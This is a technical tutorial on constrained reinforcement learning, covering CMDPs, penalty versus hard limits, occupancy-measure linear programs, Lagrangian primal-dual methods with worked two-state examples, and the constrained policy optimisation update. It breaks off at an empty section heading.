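# Constrained reinforcement learning: maximising return under limits, and how hard limits differ from hard exploration

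## How reinforcement learning works with costs and limits

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that earn more. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some other quantity, such as collisions or fuel use, within a stated limit. The underlying mathematics comes from operations research in the 1950s. Researchers now apply the method to robots, chemical plants and language models.

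### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building, runs on a battery and must not bump into people. Its state is everything relevant at a given moment: its position, its remaining charge and the people nearby. In each state it picks an action, such as moving one square, waiting or heading for the charger. The next state depends partly on chance, because people walk about. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and a reward for each move together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the past affects them only through the current state.

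Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. One trip from the charger and back is an episode, and the episode's total reward is its return. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ just below 1, which favours speed. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

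The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The expected return, J(π), is the return averaged over the randomness in the building and the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J(π).

Improving a policy requires a measure of which actions helped. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines the quantities that most algorithms use for this. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under the current policy. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the robot is at a corner and can cut through a busy lobby, with an expected return of 8, or take a quiet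 corridor, with an expected return of 6. If its current policy picks each route half the time, the corner has a value of 7, the lobby has an advantage of +1 and the corridor has an advantage of −1.

Policy gradient methods turn advantages into better behaviour. The policy is typically a neural network with parameters θ, and the gradient of the expected return (without discounting) is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

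The algorithm runs some episodes, then makes each action that had a positive advantage slightly more probable and each action that had a negative one slightly less probable. If the update raises the lobby's probability to 0.7, the value of the corner rises to 7.4. The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, because the episodes are samples from them. Murphy notes that estimates made this way can vary a great deal from sample to sample, which slows learning, and that the method is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy.

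### A cost with its own limit

Nothing so far discourages the robot from hitting people in the lobby. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, which here is 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Write J_C(π) for the expected total cost of an episode and d for the limit. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint. If there are several costs, each with its own limit, the policy must satisfy all of them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives each cost its own value and advantage functions, defined exactly as they are for reward, so the same sampling methods can estimate both. Reward and cost conflict when an option has a positive advantage in both, as the lobby can.

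A discounted limit gives less weight to late accidents. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore judge finished policies on undiscounted totals, although the algorithms they test learn from discounted estimates.

Giving collisions a negative reward discourages them but doesn't forbid them, because an agent will accept the penalty whenever the reward outweighs it. The recycling robot in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* is a similar case. It can search for cans, wait or recharge, and if its battery runs flat, someone has to rescue it. Needing a rescue is a bad outcome for the robot, but it is still allowed to take that risk.

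The delivery robot shows how a fixed penalty can fail to replace a limit. Suppose the lobby causes 0.3 collisions per trip on average, the corridor causes 0.1, and the limit is 0.2. The best policy within the limit takes the lobby half the time and has an average return of 7. If a penalty of w points per collision replaces the limit, the lobby scores 8 − 0.3w and the corridor 6 − 0.1w. When w is below 10, the robot always takes the lobby and breaks the limit. When w is above 10, it always takes the corridor, which is safer than the limit requires and loses a point of return. At w = 10, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the penalty does not single out the even split.

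In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) use examples of this sort to argue against fixed penalties in general. In one, the task is to minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Any penalty coefficient under 1 leads to the point that ignores the limit, and any coefficient over 1 leads to a needlessly cautious one. Their more practical objection is that anyone can check a limit of 0.2 collisions per trip against the robot's record, while a coefficient of 10 sets only an exchange rate between return and collisions. Finding a coefficient that produces the desired level takes trial and error. In one experiment, searching for a coefficient that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven full training runs. They also point out that lowering a coefficient relaxes a requirement just as raising a limit does, but can pass for routine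 tuning. They accept that a penalty may work better when a quantity really is a preference to trade against others.

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, argues that merging reward and cost at even the best exchange rate does not solve the constrained problem, for the reason shown by the robot example at w = 10. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion about most tasks with several objectives and most risk-sensitive tasks. These results do not rule out changing the exchange rate during training,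 as Lagrange multiplier methods do until the agent meets the limit.

### Four kinds of limit

The CMDP defined above limits an average, and whether that is appropriate depends on the harm. For example, an action that uses 2 or 8 units of charge with equal probability exactly meets an average limit of 5, but it breaks a hard limit of 5 half the time. There are many ways to formulate the limit, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ones. For most purposes, four groups are enough.

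| What the limit applies to | Condition | A number for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average total cost per episode is at most d | At most 0.2 collisions per trip on average |
| Bad episodes | Their probability, or their average severity, stays below a threshold | At least 99 trips in 100 without any collision |
| Each step | The cost of every single step stays below a threshold | Never more than 5 units of charge in one move |
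| A budget in every episode | The total cost of every single episode stays within the budget | Never more than 100 units of charge in one trip |

An expected-cost constraint is the easiest to work with because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, but it gives the weakest guarantee for any single episode. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant that must stay below a maximum temperature. It describes the CMDP guarantee as only statistical, since single violations remain possible as long as the average over many episodes is low enough.

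In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, 90 out of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other ten cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 100. This worst-tenth average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and limiting it is a way to limit severity. When they evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, the worst-tenth average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the ordinary average limit, so the mean cost alone would have shown that most of these policies were unsafe.

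A limit can also apply to the probability of a bad episode. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require the robot to stay in a safe region for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and they stress that no expected-cost limit is equivalent to this. Holding the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 does hold the chance of at least one unsafe step to 1 per cent, because that chance can never exceed the expected number. But a robot can meet the 1 per cent limit and still exceed the expected-cost limit. If it gets wedged against a desk for 50 steps on one trip in 200, its chance of a bad trip is only 0.5 per cent, yet it averages 0.25 unsafe steps per trip, which is 25 times the expected-cost limit of 0.01.

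A per-step limit applies to every move, but it can vary. Wachi and colleagues mention speed limits that change along a road. A per-step limit also isn't always hard. One of their seven formulations limits the expected cost at each step, so the action that burns 2 or 8 units would still satisfy a limit of 5. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) instead requires the constraint to hold at every step of every trajectory, because a policy can be optimal under a cumulative limit while individual trajectories violate the condition.

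A budget in every episode suits quantities that run out. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. A per-step limit is not enough, since thirty moves at 5 units each would use 150 units when the battery holds only 100. The robot's allowed actions also depend on how much energy it has already used. When it is one move from the charger, it can take the action that uses either 2 or 8 units if it has 8 left, but not if it has 6. The state therefore has to include the remaining budget. A battery gauge already provides this, but for a limit on collisions, a count of past collisions would have to be added to the state.

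When the cost limit is zero, average and hard limits are equivalent. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this to express the hard rule "never enter an unsafe state" as an expected-cost constraint with d = 0, so standard CMDP methods apply. The equivalence holds only if the policy reaches zero average cost, since a policy that ends up slightly above it has broken the hard rule in some episodes. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero can also lead to poor reward.

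### Exploration, and three questions to keep apart

All of this assumes that the agent finds worthwhile behaviour. To do so it must explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know instead of those that already look good. In a simple method called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Exploration is harder when reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. If the robot must choose correctly between two doors at each of 20 junctions before it gets any reward, random choices succeed about once in a million trips, and every trip before the first success gets the same zero reward. This difficulty is separate from limits, because the robot would still be stuck if every action were permitted.

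Exploration can make an agent break a limit. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, ε-greedy gives every action at least a 2 per cent chance in every state, including one that would drive into a person. If designers know in advance which actions are forbidden, they can use an action mask to set the probability of those actions to zero. Otherwise, the agent may have to learn which actions are dangerous by trying them.

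Any result in this field can be judged by whether the final policy respects the limit, whether the agent respects it while learning, and whether the agent finds good behaviour at all. Meeting one of these criteria is little evidence of meeting the others.

*SB-TRPO* states that it addresses only the final policy, and assumes that training happens in simulation or some other place where violations do no harm. This is reasonable for a delivery robot that learns in a simulator. It is not reasonable for the applications that *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers, such as planetary exploration and healthcare, where the constraint has to hold with probability one from the start of training. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists whether each method has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, after convergence, or both. It lists neither guarantee for several of the best-known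 practical methods.

Mestres and colleagues offer a guarantee during training. Their algorithm estimates the reward gradient from sampled episodes, then picks the nearest update direction that satisfies a condition designed to keep the policy feasible. If the starting policy is safe, any constraint violation stays, with high probability, within a margin that shrinks as the sample grows but never falls below the bias in the estimates. Confidence in the guarantee falls with each update, so a failure chance of 0.0001 per update leaves 90 per cent confidence after a thousand updates. If the constraint is a collision probability of at most δ, a robot that satisfies it throughout training may still collide occasionally. Controllers trained with this method in simulation worked directly on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though that implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

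The question about good behaviour is the easiest to overlook, because a robot can keep a perfect safety record by never leaving its charging bay. Tetteh and Fleming report a similar result for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, CPO had a mean cost of 19 but a return of just 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25 on the same task, at mean costs around 50. High returns were therefore possible, but these figures don't show whether CPO failed to find a policy that combined a high return with a cost under 25, or whether no such policy exists.

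## A two-state problem and the primal-dual method

The delivery robot's best policy within its limit was a mixture of two routes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, by Csaba Szepesvári, gives a smaller problem of the same kind that can be solved by hand. It is easiest to follow when restated with a cost.

There are two states, left and right. An episode starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. On the left, the agent can move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. On the right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and no cost. Only the first step's reward and cost count, and the expected cost may be at most 0.2.

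A policy is then a single number q, the probability of moving right from the left state:

J = 0.2 + 0.8q and J_C = 0.8q.

Without the limit, the agent would always move right, for a return of 1 and a cost of 0.8. The limit requires q ≤ 0.25, so the best policy stays left with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so the only two here are always moving right and always staying left. The first breaks the limit, and the second earns 0.2, half as much as the best policy.

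An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best wherever the episode starts. Here, the best behaviour in the left state also depends on how often the agent starts there, because all the episodes share one cost allowance. If every episode started on the left, the agent could move right only 20 per cent of the time; if half of them did, it could move right 40 per cent of the time.

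Randomising can be hard to defend. Szepesvári mentions a website that rolls dice to decide what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to solve. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every large case in reasonable time. The proof uses the classic hard problem of finding a round trip through a road network that visits each of N towns exactly once. Each town becomes a state, each road becomes an action, and every departure from the home town earns a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that keeps returning home follows a fixed loop of some length m, and its discounted return is 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints can force the return to equal its value for m = N, and a deterministic policy satisfies both only if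 the round trip exists.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

With randomised policies allowed, a standard method solves any CMDP that has finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. It works with how often the agent takes each action in each state, instead of with the policy itself. The occupancy measure of a policy is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

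the discounted frequency of each state-action pair, scaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. In the two-state problem γ is 0, so only the first step contributes. The three frequencies are 0.8(1 − q) for staying left, 0.8q for moving right and 0.2 for starting on the right.

This change of variables turns return and cost into weighted sums. The return is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and the cost has the same form. A problem with several steps is much more complicated when written in terms of the policy's probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state involves products of the probabilities of earlier choices.

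The frequencies must also be consistent with how the agent moves. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then for every state

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). The left side is how often the agent is in s, and the right side is how often it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Maximising the return subject to these equations, to x ≥ 0 and to the cost limit is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. In the example, the program maximises x(left, move) + x(right, stay), where the two left-hand frequencies add up to 0.8, the right-hand one is 0.2 and x(left, move) is at most 0.2. The solution is 0.6 for staying left, 0.2 for moving right and 0.2 for starting on the right. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives back the policy, and 0.2/0.8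 is the 25 per cent found above.

This description implies that the agent gains nothing from remembering the past, since any policy that uses history has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. It also implies a limit on how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. Szepesvári cites a result from Eitan Altman's textbook on CMDPs that, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. The two-state problem has one constraint, and its optimal policy randomises in one state.

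The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair, and solving it requires all the transition probabilities. A robot with a camera has far too many states for this, and its designers rarely know the probabilities. Methods that learn from samples therefore usually do not solve the linear program directly.

### A price for cost

That route attaches a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of cost above the limit. The result is the Lagrangian:

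L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimise L. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise λ without bound and drive L to minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the ordinary return. Maximising L against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

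Now reverse the order, so that the price comes first and the agent responds. For a fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, which any standard algorithm can attempt. In the two-state problem,

L = 0.2 + 0.2λ + 0.8q(1 − λ).

Always moving right is best when λ is below 1, and always staying is best when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the last term vanishes, and every q from 0 to 1 gives L = 0.4. This is the correct multiplier, but maximising L with it can produce any policy, including the one whose cost is four times the limit.

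Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, every strategy wins equally often, but only an even mixture leaves the opponent with no way to gain by switching. Likewise, q = 0.25 is the only policy at which no change in λ lowers L. If q is higher, raising λ lowers L, and if q is lower, reducing λ lowers it.

The multiplier λ can still be used to find the best feasible return. Let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy achieves at a given λ. It is 1 − 0.6λ for λ up to 1 and 0.2 + 0.2λ above that, so its minimum is 0.4, at λ = 1. D(λ) can never be less than the best feasible return, because a feasible policy's L is its return plus λ times any unused allowance. The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of D(λ) and the best feasible return. Here both are 0.4, so the gap is zero.

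Allowing randomised policies closes the duality gap. If the designers allowed only deterministic policies, the lowest D(λ) would still be 0.4 but the best feasible return would be 0.2, leaving a gap of 0.2. With randomised policies, any mixture of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, so the set of achievable returns and costs is convex. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of policies and approximately zero for sufficiently rich parametrised ones, such as large neural networks. It also cautions that a zero gap does not mean the problem can always be solved.

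The result can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to satisfy the limit under the worst of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a non-zero gap, which disappears when the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single value. The gap probably arises because the worst case for return may not be the worst case for cost, so one set of frequencies no longer describes both.

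An upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier is also useful, because an algorithm can use it to cap the multiplier. The lowest possible cost in the two-state problem is 0, which is 0.2 below the limit. This margin is called the Slater constant. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound: the optimal multiplier is at most the return that a policy below the limit gives up, divided by its margin. Always staying gives up 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and has a margin of 0.2, so the bound is 1, which is the exact multiplier in this problem. When the margin is small, the guaranteed cap may be very high.

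### Does one reward suffice for any goal?

Szepesvári used the tie at λ = 1 to argue against Sutton's reward hypothesis. For any fixed reward on states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal. Neither deterministic policy solves the two-state problem, so no fixed reward can have the correct mixture as its only optimum.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a more realistic example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If it chooses between the available actions with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places. A deterministic policy always leaves the base for the same region and so neglects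 the other, however the designers weight the three places.

How much this proves depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. At λ = 1 the correct mixture is one of the optimal policies, which may be enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is a single deterministic policy, some reward always expresses it. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the task does, because learners in complex problems rarely reach the optimum and have to choose among imperfect policies. By this test, no single reward can express the task of maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. In the two-state problem, the expected value of any fixed reward is a straight line in q, so it rises throughout, falls throughout or stays level. The constrained task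 ranks policies higher as q increases to 0.25, but ranks every policy beyond that point below all the feasible ones.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues reply directly to Szepesvári. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and they prove that a single reward can represent it if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four come from classical expected utility theory. The preference must compare any two options (completeness), contain no cycles (transitivity) and stay the same when both options are mixed equally with a third (independence), and any option ranked between two others must be exactly as good as some mixture of those two (continuity). The fifth governs how strongly a preference carries over when the same first step is added to both options.

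Constrained goals violate independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an example of four histories, but the two-state problem works as well. The constrained objective prefers q = 0.25 to q = 1, because q = 1 is infeasible. This preference reverses when each is mixed with "always stay" and "always stay" gets a weight of three quarters. The mixture with q = 0.25 becomes q = 0.0625, which earns 0.25, while the mixture with q = 1 becomes q = 0.25, which is feasible and earns 0.4. Continuity fails because any mixture of q = 0.25 and q = 1 that gives q = 1 some weight is infeasible, so none is exactly as good as always staying.

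On this account, constrained problems can fall outside what Bowling and colleagues count as goals. That rescues the hypothesis only if independence is a reasonable demand. The reversal happens because an average limit lets harmless episodes make up for harmful ones, so whether a policy is acceptable depends on what it is combined with. A company with an annual emissions cap has to rank its options this way, and it is hard to see why that should not count as having a goal.

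Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley raise more practical objections in a response to *Reward is Enough*, in which David Silver, Sutton and others argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues agree, but reply that in some environments no weights lead to the best compromise. They also consider a reward that applies the threshold directly. A total can reach its threshold and later fall below it, so the agent would receive a reward only at the end of the episode, which makes the reward sparse. Scoring each episode this way also changes the limit. In the two-state problem, a threshold of 0.2 on each episode's cost would forbid moving right altogether, because one move costs 1.

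There are two ways to keep a single reward signal. One is to let it change during learning. Zahavy and colleagues show that when a second player keeps adjusting the reward and an ordinary algorithm maximises it, the average of the resulting policies approaches the solution. The other is to enlarge the state, which remains possible because Szepesvári's theorem only rules out turning a CMDP into an ordinary problem with the same states and actions. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of the constraint to the state and reshapes the reward according to how each action changes that record. The strong form of the hypothesis, with one fixed reward on the original states, fails for average limits. But algorithms built for a single reward remain useful as components, and Szepesvári took this as a reason to study the simpler problem first.

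### The updates, round by round

A primal-dual method searches for the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) together. In each round it improves the policy for the reward r − λc, measures the policy's cost and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy has allowance to spare. The algorithm can estimate J_C from sampled episodes.

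In the two-state problem, suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier in every round, the multiplier starts at 0, and η is 0.4. Always moving right exceeds the limit by 0.6, so it raises the multiplier by 0.24. Always staying is 0.2 under the limit, so it lowers the multiplier by 0.08.

| Round | Price λ | Best action on the left | Expected cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
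| 1 | 0 | Move right | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | Move right | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | Move right | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.72 | Move right | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.96 | Move right | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1.20 | Stay | 0 | 1.12 |
| 7 | 1.12 | Stay | 0 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1.04 | Stay | 0 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.96 | Move right | 0.8 | 1.20 |

From round 5 on, the same four rounds repeat forever: one in which the agent always moves right and three in which it always stays. The price oscillates around 1, and the policy never comes near q = 0.25, but the average of the policies does. The average q is 0.28 after 100 rounds, with a cost of 0.224, and 0.253 after 1,000 rounds, with a cost of 0.202. The remaining excess comes from the opening rounds, when the price was too low. As long as the price has not been cut off at zero, it equals η times the total excess cost so far. Since the price never goes above 1.2, the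 total excess never goes above 3, so the average excess per round becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows.

Stopping the algorithm is therefore a problem, because whichever round is last, the final policy either reaches four times the limit or earns half the possible return. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the duality gap is zero, because the right Lagrange multiplier doesn't determine the right policy. With neural networks, the policy usually changes in small steps instead of jumping, but it can still swing back and forth across the limit.

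Zhou and colleagues distinguish two measures of violation. "Soft" violation adds up the differences from the limit over all rounds, so policies below the limit offset those above it. "Hard" violation adds up only the excesses. After 1,000 rounds of the example, the soft violation is 2.4 and the hard violation is about 152, and only the hard violation keeps growing. Hard violation still uses each policy's expected cost, so it is a weaker test than requiring every episode to meet the limit. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for one of their algorithms, the hard violation of the returned policies grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

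### Using the average, or making the last policy settle

One remedy is to use the average itself, by storing every policy and drawing one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory, and that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. In the example, someone who drew one of the 1,000 policies and kept it would have about a one in four chance of getting one that always moves right.

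Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the Lagrange multiplier as part of its state and responds well to any value of it. After training, the agent keeps measuring its costs and updating the multiplier, so it switches between behaviours as in the table. They prove that the long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability one, and that the return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. This suits a patrol robot that runs for months, but is less suitable for a short task, which might consist entirely of high-cost opening rounds.

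Another approach is to change the relative speeds of the two updates. Szepesvári observed that almost all CMDP papers with separate speeds updated the policy quickly and the Lagrange multiplier slowly, and he argued that the policy would then keep swinging between extremes. He recommended updating the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly, so that the policy faces a steep penalty almost as soon as it crosses the limit and little or none while it stays below. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, only the slower variable settled at its correct value. He found the slow, oscillating convergence worrying, and he had not seen a complete proof for his version.

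Recent last-iterate methods, so called because their guarantees cover the final policy, mostly remove the tie itself. Lu and colleagues add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, with a weight τ. In the two-state problem, the best response to a price then becomes

q = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as the price rises. Each price now has exactly one best policy, and q = 0.25 corresponds to λ = 1 + τ ln 3. With τ = 0.1 that is about 1.11. If the agent again finds the best policy in every round and η is still 0.4, q starts close to 1, falls to 0.65 in round 5 and 0.28 in round 7, and reaches 0.252 in round 10. After that it settles at 0.25. This is the order of updates that Szepesvári warned against, with the policy fast and the price slow, and it works because a small change in price no longer flips the policy.

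Entropy rewards randomness even where a deterministic choice would be better, so a large entropy weight τ can distort the solution. A small τ makes the policy's response to the Lagrange multiplier steep again. With τ = 0.01 and η = 0.4, q no longer settles at 0.25 in the example, and the multiplier has to move in smaller steps.

Lu and colleagues also add a term that pulls the Lagrange multiplier gently towards zero, which makes the effect of earlier errors fade. But with a weight of 0.01 on this term and τ = 0.1, the cost in the two-state problem would settle at about 0.211 instead of 0.2. The final policy would be feasible only in the relaxed sense, which allows the cost to exceed the limit slightly.

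Finding the best policy in every round takes a lot of computation, so a more practical version of the method makes a single policy update after each change in the multiplier on the cost. If the multiplier changes slowly, the best policy does too, and one update is enough to keep up with it. This version was tested on a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two actions with no change of state. Stated in terms of cost, one arm earns 1 and costs 1, the other earns 0 and costs 0, and the limit is 0.3, so the best policy picks the first arm 30 per cent of the time. An established primal-dual method was still oscillating over 1,000 updates. The new method, with 950 updates followed by 50 more at a fixed multiplier, settled close to the best policy, with almost no loss of return and almost no violation of the limit.

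The number of policy updates that guarantees an error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/ε² if the algorithm nearly solves the policy problem in every round, but as 1/ε⁵ if it makes only one update per round. Starting from a policy that is already close to the best one for the initial Lagrange multiplier reduces the second rate to 1/ε³·⁵. Making the error ten times smaller therefore multiplies the guaranteed number of updates by about 100, 100,000 and 3,200 in these three cases. These are worst-case bounds, and actual running times may be much shorter. Several earlier guarantees also required that episodes could start in every state, but Lu and colleagues do not assume this.

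In two further tests, on grid problems with 21 and 25 states, the method converged faster than five earlier ones and did not oscillate. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks to future work. Experiments on simulated robots have mostly used the plain primal-dual method as a baseline, and some later ones damp the swings in the Lagrange multiplier with PID control, a standard engineering technique.

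## Constrained policy optimisation on simulated robots

A primal-dual method raises the penalty on cost only after a policy has exceeded the limit, as in the opening rounds of the two-state problem. This is harmless in a simulator, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) considers an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product in a working factory, where a bad policy could damage the plant or injure someone. The paper aims to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it, not just the final one. Its algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), therefore estimates a new policy's cost before the agent runs it.

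### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

The ideal update would consider all policies close to the current one, discard those over the limit and pick the one with the highest return. The difficulty is that the agent only has episodes from its current policy, π. An exact identity gives the cost of any other policy π′:

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

Here A_C is the cost advantage under π, and the average is over the states π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The agent has no data on the states π′ visits, so CPO averages over the states π visits instead. This approximation is the surrogate cost, and the surrogate return has the same form.

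For example, the delivery robot from earlier takes the lobby half the time at its corner and averages 0.2 collisions per trip. The lobby has a cost advantage of +0.1 and the corridor −0.1. If the new policy takes the lobby 70 per cent of the time, the predicted cost is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24. This prediction is exact because the robot makes only one decision and still starts from the same corner. It could be wrong if the lobby led to a second junction that the robot had visited too rarely in the old episodes.

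CPO keeps this error small by restricting each update to a trust region. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and current policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, must average no more than a threshold δ over the states that the current policy visits. With δ = 0.01, the value in the experiments below, the delivery robot could raise the lobby's probability from 50 to about 57 per cent in one update. CPO takes the trust region from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an earlier method without cost limits, and adds the requirement that the surrogate cost stay within the limit.

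### One update by hand

For a neural network, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it again. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and c the current cost minus the limit. CPO treats return and cost as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic with matrix H:

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

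Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0), H equal to the identity matrix and δ = 0.5. The trust region is then a circle of radius 1. Increasing either parameter raises the return, but only increasing the first raises the cost. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.71, 0.71). If the policy is exactly at its limit, so that c = 0, the first parameter must not increase and the best step is (0, 1).

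The solution always has the form Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost and κ is a second multiplier that sets the step length. At c = 0, both equal 1. The vector g − λb is the gradient of return minus λ times cost, so CPO moves in the same direction as a primal-dual method would with the same λ. But CPO solves for λ from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the previous value. The table shows how λ depends on c in this example.

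| Cost minus limit, c | Step | λ | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| −0.5 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.42 | +1.37 | +0.50 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 1.58 | +0.37 | −0.50 |
| 1.2 | (−1, 0) | none | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the last row, no step inside the trust region can bring the cost down to the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores return:

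Δ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b.

Here that gives (−1, 0), which also lowers the return. The recovery step leaves the cost 0.2 above the limit, so the policy needs at least one more corrective update.

Finding λ and κ takes little computation, even for a large network. With a single cost limit there is a formula for both, and each further limit adds one unknown. Working with H takes far more, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the iterative conjugate gradient method, so it never inverts H.

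Because the straight lines and the quadratic are approximations, CPO finishes with a line search. It tries the full step, recomputes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check reuses the episodes that produced the step, so it can catch errors from the straight-line approximation but not costs in states the old policy never visited.

### What the theorem guarantees

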